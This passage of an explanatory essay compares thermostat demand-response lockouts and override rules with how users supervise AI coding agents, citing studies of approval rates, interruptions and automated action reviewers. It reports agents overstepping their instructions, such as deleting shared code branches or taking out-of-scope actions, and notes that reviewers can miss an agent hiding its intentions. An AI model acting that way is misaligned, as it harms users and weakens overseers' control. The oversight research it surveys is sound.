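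EnergyHub tells customers on its AC Rewards sign-up page, which lists Colorado's payments, that they can "opt out of any event, any time". This is false if Xcel still reserves the right to call mandatory events.

In August 2026 another Colorado customer, Kyri Baker, wanted to set her thermostat to 75°F so her daughter could fall asleep, but it wouldn't go below 79°F. 94 Rock's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026), which quotes her interview with Denver's KUSA television, links the case to Saver's Switch. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) names AC Rewards instead. AC Rewards is more likely, because Saver's Switch cycles the air conditioner and doesn't change the thermostat. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reports that she recalls the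 message as "You are not allowed to lower your thermostat set point". The Daily Dot could not verify her account.

It is unclear whether this was a second emergency lockout. 94 Rock mentions an appeal to keep thermostats at 78°F or higher from 3 pm to 10 pm, but that matches a press release from a year earlier (Xcel Energy, 2025), so it is no evidence of an emergency in August 2026. Baker also said that opting out should be easier for households with infants or elderly people, which may mean that residents could opt out. If so, the message worked almost as well as a lock, because a resident who reads "you are not allowed" and believes it will probably stop trying.

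### How a lockout works

A lockout on a modern thermostat can depend on a single setting. The manufacturer ecobee runs an online service through which other companies' software can send events to thermostats. ecobee's *POST Issue Demand Response* explains that events are optional or mandatory, and that users may not cancel mandatory ones. The software chooses between them with a true-or-false value called "isOptional", described in ecobee's *Event Object*. ecobee's rule is stricter than the standard that Zepben documents, where the mandatory flag is only a warning of a penalty.

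Sensi's *How can I opt out of an Active Savings Event?* likewise tells users they can't opt out of mandatory events and should contact their energy provider. Both brands were eligible for AC Rewards in South Dakota in 2024, according to Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-21* (2024). By contrast, Google's agreement for its Rush Hour Rewards program says customers can override an event by turning the thermostat or using the app.

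Residents can't override the older remote switches at all. These switches cut off the compressor directly, while the thermostat keeps signaling for cooling and its display looks normal, so a resident can easily mistake an event for a breakdown, as Bledsoe apparently did.

An override can also be part of the equipment's design. CTA-2045 is a standard for a socket on household appliances where a utility or its contractor can plug in a communication module. *Performance Test Results* (2017), from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, reports a laboratory test of one Emerson thermostat built to this standard. An ordinary event raised the setpoint by 4°F, and a "critical peak" event raised it by 8°F. In the simulated house, the critical event kept the air conditioner off for about 5 hours and 40 minutes.

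The testers then started another critical event and pressed the override button after 13 minutes, when the room had reached 75°F. The air conditioner came on immediately, and the thermostat displayed the override and automatically reported it to the operator. EPRI says the override isn't technically necessary for adding more solar power to the grid, but considers it a required feature because it keeps the consumer in control and encourages people to join.

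The report to the operator matters because a utility that learns of an override within seconds, rather than from meter data the next day, can look for the missing reduction elsewhere. Emerson also sold the Sensi thermostats, so the same manufacturer has supported both a guaranteed override and a lock. Whether a resident can refuse depends largely on how the program is designed, not on what the hardware can do.

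How warm a house gets while its thermostat is locked depends on how the utility controls the air conditioner. Xcel's Minnesota terms let it either raise the setpoint or repeatedly turn the compressor off for 15 minutes and then let it run for 15. A raised setpoint still limits how warm the house gets if the air conditioner works. Under cycling, a house that needs 40 minutes of cooling an hour to stay at 78°F gets at most 30, so it will get warmer than that, and no thermostat setting limits how warm. Cycling could explain the reports of 88°F in 2022, but so could air conditioners that were too weak or had failed.

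### The case for blocking overrides

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. O'Connor (2026), in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that excess demand can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts. To prevent this, a utility that runs short can impose rolling blackouts, cutting off one area after another. This is much harsher than keeping volunteers' homes at 79°F for a few hours, because it stops fans, refrigerators and medical equipment as well as air conditioners, and it affects people who never joined a program or received a payment.

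Suppose an event reduces a home's demand by 1 kW, and a home without an event uses 3 kW. If the grid has no power to spare, the utility has to cut off one home completely for every three households that override, and the person who loses power has no say in those three decisions.

Overrides also tend to come when the grid is under more strain, because hot weather adds to that strain and, in Ontario, generally led more people to opt out. When South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy whether all its customers could opt out at once, the company answered in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that they could in a voluntary event, but not in one that the regional grid operator required.

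The grid operator has good reason to insist on this, because it plans for demand response much as it plans for power plants, and either is worth less if it might not be available on the hottest day. According to O'Connor, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires demand response to be quantifiable and reliable, and since 2008 FERC has required demand response and generation to be treated similarly. Xcel expects a capacity shortage in Colorado and is counting on demand response to help cover it.

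Lockouts probably cause most participants little discomfort. When Guidehouse surveyed AC Rewards customers on a day without an event, nearly half reported a change in comfort, so events don't cause all the discomfort people attribute to them. However, the survey predates the first lockout, and an average is weak evidence about the hottest houses.

A utility can also allow overrides and enrol extra homes to make up for them. If it expects 20% of homes to override, enrolling 25% more gives the reduction it needs (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). This costs more, but works as long as the override rate is predictable. The argument for a lock is strongest in an emergency unlike any the utility has seen, when past override rates may be a poor guide.

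### What overrides cost in dependable capacity

Grid planners measure how much they can rely on a resource by its effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. An analyst models how often the grid would run short of power, adds the resource to the model, which makes shortages rarer, and then raises demand until shortages are as frequent as before. The extra demand is the resource's ELCC, which planners often express as a share of the resource's maximum output. If a program can cut demand by up to 100 MW, and the grid can then serve 34 MW more demand with the same risk of shortage, the program's ELCC is 34%.

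*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* estimated that, for the 403 thermostats in Southern California, overrides lowered the program's effective load carrying capability (ELCC) from 34% to 25%, a loss of about a quarter of its dependable capacity.

Later versions of the study give different figures for the loss. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, in *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, report a loss of 10%, which rises to 25% when they extend the results to all single-family homes in California. The later paper's title says that overrides "can halve" the reliability value. The 10% may be the same result as the earlier 10 percentage points, but the range from a quarter to a half shows that the loss depends on the grid model as well as on the residents. The study's estimate of lost energy savings was also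 much higher than that of Sarran's team, so planners shouldn't treat its ELCC figures as settled.

Even with no overrides, the ELCC was only 34%, so banning overrides completely would recover 9 of the 75 percentage points between the program and a perfectly reliable resource. The rest is presumably due to factors such as the limited hours of events and days when people need less cooling.

A ban on overrides could also reduce dependable capacity if it drove people away. With these figures, a program with a lock would have to keep at least 25/34, or about 74%, of its participants to provide as much dependable capacity as one without. Before the 2022 lockout, AC Rewards lost an average of about 4% of its participants a year, so departures could increase a lot before the lock left Xcel with less dependable capacity. But the departure figures don't include people who decide not to join.

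ELCC depends on what the program delivers when the grid is close to running short, so a utility could recover most of the lost capacity by allowing overrides on ordinary afternoons and blocking them only in emergencies. Xcel's terms follow this pattern. But these emergencies often happen during dangerous heat, when frail people most need cooling.

Shorter events might reduce the need for a lock. Wildstein and colleagues found that after 160 minutes, overrides pushed demand above what it would have been without the program. An operator could divide its customers into two groups and give each a two-hour event in turn, so that each event ended before that point. But only half the homes would be cutting back at any time, and the first group's air conditioners would be working hard to cool their homes during the second group's event. Guidehouse made a similar suggestion for AC Rewards, whose events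 in 2020 lasted four or six hours.

### British, German and EU rules

Since June 30, 2022, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 have required new car chargers sold for homes and workplaces in Great Britain to have an override. A charger must come with default charging hours outside peak demand, which the owner can accept, change or remove when first using it. It must also delay each start by a random time, normally up to ten minutes, so that thousands of cars don't begin charging at the same moment. The owner must be able to override the default hours, the random delay and any demand response.

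As an exception for safety, the regulations require a charger to block any override that could endanger someone. The regulations cover the charger's design but not the price of electricity, so an energy supplier can still make an override expensive by setting higher prices at peak times.

Germany instead guarantees a minimum supply. Under section 14a of its Energy Industry Act and the regulator's rules that took effect on January 1, 2024, the local grid operator can temporarily limit the power drawn by heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and batteries when the grid is at risk of overload. The rules cover new equipment that can draw more than 4.2 kW. The operator must generally leave each device at least 4.2 kW, and it can't limit the household's other electricity use. In return, the owner pays lower network charges, and the operator can't refuse or delay the connection because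 the grid is short of capacity.

The resident has no button for refusing the limit, but the limit only slows a device down and doesn't stop it. A car that needs 20 kWh would take about 1 hour 50 minutes to charge at 11 kW and 4 hours 45 minutes at 4.2 kW. A household with several devices can use an energy management system to decide which of them gets the available power.

Owners get a discount, as in Xcel's program, but participation is compulsory for new equipment. An owner who objects can only buy a smaller device or none. Older equipment is exempt if its owner had no previous agreement with the grid operator.

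Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, decide not to use it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The overseer must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

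The "safe state" matters because stopping abruptly can do harm. If a utility cancelled an event in 22,000 hot homes at once, most of the air conditioners would start together, and the surge could cause the shortage that the event was meant to prevent. Britain's random delay deals with the same problem.

The AI Act gives the power to override a high-risk AI system to the people assigned to oversee it, not to the people it affects. If a utility used such a system to help run the electricity supply, Article 14 would protect the control room's ability to override it, but wouldn't give a resident any power over the thermostat. An ordinary coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its users can't rely on Article 14 either, unless someone uses the agent for a purpose on the list.

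The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, so the duty may start later than the 2024 text provides.

| Arrangement | How control begins | Who can refuse in the moment |
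|---|---|---|
| Xcel's Minnesota terms | The customer enrols | The customer, except in mandatory events |
| California's thermostat specification | The occupant enables or keeps the automatic response | The occupant, for any single event |
| British charger regulations | The owner accepts or changes the default hours | The owner, unless it would be dangerous |
| German section 14a | The law applies it to large new devices | Nobody in the home, but the device keeps a minimum supply |
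| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An organisation puts a high-risk system to use | The people assigned to oversee it |

### Consent in advance and refusal in the moment

The best argument for relying on consent given in advance is that some promises are worthless if people can withdraw them when they matter. Xcel pays customers all year for help that it may need on only a few afternoons. If they take the money and override in an emergency, other customers bear the cost. Some commenters on Baker's video made the same point. A contract also gives people time to weigh the payment against the discomfort calmly, and they can decline if they dislike the terms.

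This argument assumes that people know what they are accepting. A customer who reads that they can leave any event at any time hasn't meaningfully agreed to a lockout, even if the full terms allow one. Circumstances can also change after someone consents. Bledsoe's consent was ten years old, and in that time a household can gain a baby or an elderly parent, or someone can fall ill. A lockout also affects people who never signed the contract, such as a child or a guest.

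Being able to refuse in the moment solves these problems because the resident can use information that nobody had at enrolment. But it also lets people refuse for trivial reasons. Suppose an event would endanger someone in one of every 500 homes, or 44 homes out of 22,000. If everyone can override and 15% do, the utility loses the help of 3,300 homes, most of whose residents were only uncomfortable. Preventing all overrides would keep those homes in the event but endanger people in the 44.

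As a middle option, utilities could keep the override during emergencies but charge for it, say by withholding the $25 annual payment. Many people who are only uncomfortable would probably wait, and few would leave a sick parent in the heat to save $25. The charge would be harder on poorer households, so the utility could waive it for medical reasons and check those claims after the emergency.

The thermostat could also release the lock automatically when the house gets too hot. Guidehouse suggested that Xcel consider a temperature threshold, and smart thermostats already measure indoor temperature. An automatic release would protect residents who are asleep or don't know about the event. But a thermostat in a cool hallway wouldn't detect the heat in an upstairs bedroom, so the automatic release shouldn't be the only protection.

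Telling people to phone the utility is a weaker safeguard. If a lockout lasts a few hours, an appeal has to work within minutes. Nunley called Xcel about the lock, was told that no supervisor was available, and was still waiting for a call back more than a week later.

A user who turns on auto-approve for an AI agent also consents once to many later actions. But the user can normally still interrupt the agent, so this is closer to a voluntary event than to a lockout. An employer could forbid its staff to stop an agent during a critical job, for reasons similar to Xcel's. Someone would at least have decided to block the override and could answer for it, unlike when an AI system works around a restriction on its own.

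## How often do people stop or correct AI agents?

Users of AI coding agents approve nearly every action an agent asks about, and they interrupt its work in about 4% to 9% of turns. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. The largest datasets come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic is measuring its own product, so the smaller datasets from independent researchers are a useful check.

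### Ways to supervise a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a faulty login page. On the most cautious common setting, the agent asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Claude Code originally did this by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer can also ask for a plan and reject it before any work starts. On auto-approve, the agent doesn't ask for permission, but the developer can watch and interrupt. On any setting, the developer can read the finished code and ask for corrections.

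Many people set rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, while it still asks about the rest. These rules can be much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent run any program it has just written.

A prompt waits until the user responds, so t is close to 1 in the formula for override capacity, and the outcome depends mostly on whether the user reads and understands the prompt. But an interruption has to arrive in time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message set off about ten actions on average. Very roughly, then, an action takes a few seconds. A user who sees a bad deletion scroll past will often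 be too late to stop it, though they may be able to undo it from a backup.

### Experienced users auto-approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

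Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in. If so, auto-approve would be less worrying than it sounds.

Some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if nobody's judgement improved, because a person on auto-approve can't refuse an action at a prompt and has to interrupt instead. Suppose people interrupt a% of turns when they approve each action and b% on auto-approve, and neither habit changes with experience. If sessions of both kinds have about the same number of turns, the published figures require

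0.8a + 0.2b = 5

0.6a + 0.4b = 9

which gives a = 1 and b = 21. So the move to auto-approve could explain the whole increase only if people interrupted 21 times as often in that mode. That seems too large, and experienced users probably do interrupt more within the same mode.

Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than better judgement. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The study covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Some of these extremely heavy users may have interrupted 9% of turns in their first week. To find out, an analyst would have to follow the same people over time, as with the households that repeatedly override thermostats.

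Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Claude assigned these categories, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the sessions to check them.

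Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

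Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with more care elsewhere, and found no sign that they did. These developers approved actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards. Developers who reviewed code carefully were also not clearly more careful about commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can miss harm done by commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and people who had rushed.

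Anthropic's study of expertise provides better evidence for skill. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. But expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with the agent. The measure is also slightly circular, because a model rated each user's expertise based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

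Experienced users clearly supervise agents differently, but there is little evidence that they supervise them better. These studies count interruptions but not the bad actions that people failed to stop. A fair test would plant the same harmless mistakes in people's early and later sessions, with and without auto-approve, and count how many they stopped.

### Independent logs

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The Claude Code users among them interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This rate was stable over time, even though the agent wrote practically all the code that users kept in under 20% of sessions at first and in over 50% within eight months.

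The stable rate is compatible with Anthropic's curve, because Baumann and colleagues tracked it by calendar date rather than by each person's experience, and a stream of new users could hide a rise among existing ones. It also doesn't prove that people's attention stayed stable, since agents improved over the same period and may have given people less reason to interrupt. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

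In the same logs, users followed about 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work, which is much more often than they interrupted the agent. Counting only interruptions therefore misses most corrections. Correcting the agent afterwards is good enough for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late if the agent has already published a password.

The two sources give different pictures of how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the SWE-chat logs, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. The sources may differ in their users and in how they define a question, but until someone explains the gap, it would be unwise to rely on the agent to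 raise doubtful cases.

### What a 97% approval rate can tell

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

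A 3% rejection rate per prompt is compatible with frequent refusals per session, just as an 8% override rate per event was compatible with 35% of households overriding. If a session has 50 prompts and each has an independent 3% chance of rejection, the user will refuse something in

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

of sessions.

The 97% figure also leaves out many of the least cautious people, because sessions with the checks off have no prompts to approve. In the other direction, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Those clicks remove routine prompts, so the remaining prompts should be slightly more likely to deserve refusal.

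The formula for the override rate, r = πs + (1 − π)f, where f is the chance of refusing a sound action, shows how little the 3% settles. With r = 0.03, the user's alertness could be anything in these ranges:

| Share of actions that deserve refusal (π) | Possible share of them that the user catches (s) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% to 100% |
| 3% | 0% to 100% |
| 10% | 0% to 30% |
| 20% | 0% to 15% |

Many users may well click through prompts by reflex, but the 97% approval rate that Anthropic cites as a sign of this isn't evidence of it. The rate is informative only if more than 3% of the actions deserve refusal, and truly dangerous commands are presumably much rarer. If they were one in a thousand, a perfect supervisor who refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts.

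An automated reviewer at OpenAI also shows that a high approval rate doesn't mean requests go unchecked. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, which decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. The program approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, but it refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a set of artificial test cases.

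A plan tells the user in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas a prompt often contains a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares many products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, and that the usual one-line command prompt gives the least. User complaints show the consequences. Of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed, 80 involved users who had let the agent approve everything, and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do to the user's files.

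People often reject a plan in order to change it. A developer who would prefer a different design has a good reason to send back a safe plan, so π is much higher for plans than for commands. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't mean that people read plans 13 times as carefully.

### One dangerous command

Measuring s directly requires knowing which action should have been refused. To arrange this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

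Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%), regardless of how long the session had lasted.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, leaving 110 that neither stopped. Adding this kind of human review to the check would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

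The 13.6% may not apply to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files or customers to lose, so a dangerous command in a test environment may not have worried them. They may also have been paid for finishing tasks rather than for reading carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a planted command unrelated to the task should be easier to notice than a real agent's mistakes, which tend to look like reasonable steps.

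The fall from 17% to 5% suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prompts wore people down. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the point at which each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete because Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many harmless ones either side refused in the same experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic published the result to justify making the check its new default, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiment, though it shouldn't be dismissed. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constant prompts fail and asks for more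 independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of these. The figure rises to 68% without one of the seven, a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

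Several differences could explain the gap between 14% and 60%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who approved every action spent a little over two minutes deciding in total, so they had little time to tire. All participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take. Most importantly, seven of the 18 actions were bad, far more than people usually meet in real work, and this gave participants a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary coding in this respect, with one bad command among dozens of routine ones.

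People vary in how carefully they say they read an agent's permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a group of 16 people, of whom three read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of being asked.

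### Replacing routine approval with an automated check

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Unlike plain auto-approve, auto mode has a second AI model review the riskier actions before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

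The argument for the change is that manual approval takes a lot of people's attention, protects them very little and may even make them less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. In their illustration of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

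Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database may have kept manual approval on because the task was risky, which would make manual sessions look more dangerous regardless of the effect of the approval prompts.

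Critics of the change, and at times the companies themselves, say that careful users lose something by it. Anthropic conceded that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In the company's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and the user would know whether they had meant to allow that.

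Independent tests suggest that this weakness is serious. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the checkers in three coding agents approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when the request didn't state its limits, and far fewer when it did. The 89% from Anthropic's experiment therefore applies to obviously dangerous commands, not to a command that is wrong only because the files belong to a colleague.

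The catch rates leave out another loss. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompted actions are dangerous (an invented figure). The user catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did, and refuses 3% of all prompts. The automated check catches 83% and blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's earlier tests.

| Per 10,000 prompted actions | User | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 | 1 | 8 |
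| Other actions refused | 299 | 40 |

The check is clearly better at preventing damage, but the user's 299 other refusals aren't necessarily mistakes. Many would be because the agent was taking the wrong approach, and refusing then saves the user from having to undo the work later. Under auto mode, the user would have to notice the problem while the agent was working or correct it afterwards.

An agent can also ask for approval of only some actions. In one version of Yan's test, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% among people who had to approve everything, a gap that could easily be chance. Letting people write their own rules in advance worked less well. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive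 actions they were asked about, and blocked only 40% of all excessive actions.

Anthropic and some of its critics agree that safety should depend less on asking a person to approve each action. In February the company argued against any law that would require such approval for every action, saying that people should instead be in a position to intervene when it matters. Willison would go further than a check and keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Anthropic and its critics disagree mostly about how far to trust the model that replaces the approval prompt. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to catch an agent that deliberately hides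 its intentions.

The new default will also make the records harder to interpret. Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to choose to stop approving actions, so the 20% and 40% figures were some evidence of trust. If users of coding agents resemble the Ontario thermostat owners, most of whom never moved the slider, many will now stay in auto mode because it was already on. And since they will see few prompts, their refusals will no longer show which actions they would have wanted to stop.

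Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, but it assumes users can tell beforehand which tasks are high-stakes. In one of the incidents that led Anthropic to build the check, the agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared copy of the code.

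## What weakens a person's ability to override well, and what restores it?

About one in seven of Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused a planted dangerous command, and those who had already answered many prompts were the least likely to refuse. Some may have stopped reading the prompts, while others may have read the command but expected it to be safe, or lacked the knowledge to see the danger. In real work, a person might also recognise the danger and still let the command run, because stopping it would take effort or invite blame. These failures need different remedies, even though they look the same in a log.

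### Inattention

Automation complacency occurs when the person responsible for supervising an automated system checks it less. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why motivation doesn't prevent it. Designers of industrial plants automated every task they could, including work that people did well, and left the operator to watch for rare faults. But vigilance studies had already found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens.

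Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, but too many of them confuse people, and someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. An operator who has seen the alarms work for years is unlikely to be checking for failures.

Attention also has a limit that no alarm can remove. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people, nobody can check each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A developer supervising an agent that writes code faster than anyone can read is in much the same position.

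One remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while supervising an automated engine monitor. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had not been monitoring well did this. A control group never took over. All three groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups that used manual control detected significantly more.

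The experiment ended after another 40 minutes of automation, so it can't show how often people would need to take over during a working year. It also can't show why the manual spell helped. Doing the task may have reminded people what normal readings look like, or it may have broken the monotony. A comparison group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task would have helped to separate these explanations. Still, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this remedy as empirically well understood, and its computer model of a human supervisor reproduces the effect.

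Trainees can also learn from seeing the automation fail. Bainbridge recommended simulators to give operators experience of rare events, but warned against making the live computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would rightly stop trusting it. A simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for solving problems as well as responses to particular faults.

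### Rare errors

Even an attentive supervisor may miss an error because errors are rare. Psychologists study this by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag, and varying how many of the images contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Targets are even rarer in real screening, such as breast screening in North America, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

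*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that the rarity of targets had no reliable effect on how well people could tell them from harmless items (sensitivity). Rarity mostly changed how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target (the threshold).

Suppose a supervisor unconsciously gives every action by an AI agent a suspicion score. Sound actions score 0 on average and bad ones 2.5, and in both cases the scores spread around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 2.5 is the supervisor's sensitivity. The supervisor stops any action that scores above the threshold. In 1,000 actions, 20 of them bad, two different thresholds would give these results:

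| Threshold | Share of bad actions missed | Share of sound actions stopped | Bad actions missed | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% | 2 | 104 |
| 2.10 | 34% | 2% | 7 | 18 |

Misses rise by about as much as in the experiments, where Caruso and colleagues report increases from 10% to 30% or 40%. The supervisor with the higher threshold is no less able to recognise a bad action and may not be careless. Raising the threshold lets through about five more bad actions but avoids 86 unnecessary stops, which is worthwhile unless a miss is at least 18 times as harmful as a false alarm. It may well be worthwhile for a thermostat that makes the room slightly too warm. But if an agent can delete a customer database, a miss could be thousands of times as harmful as a false alarm, and the habit of waiting for strong evidence is dangerous.

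People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" more quickly. Experience does little to prevent this, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional screeners or radiologists.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

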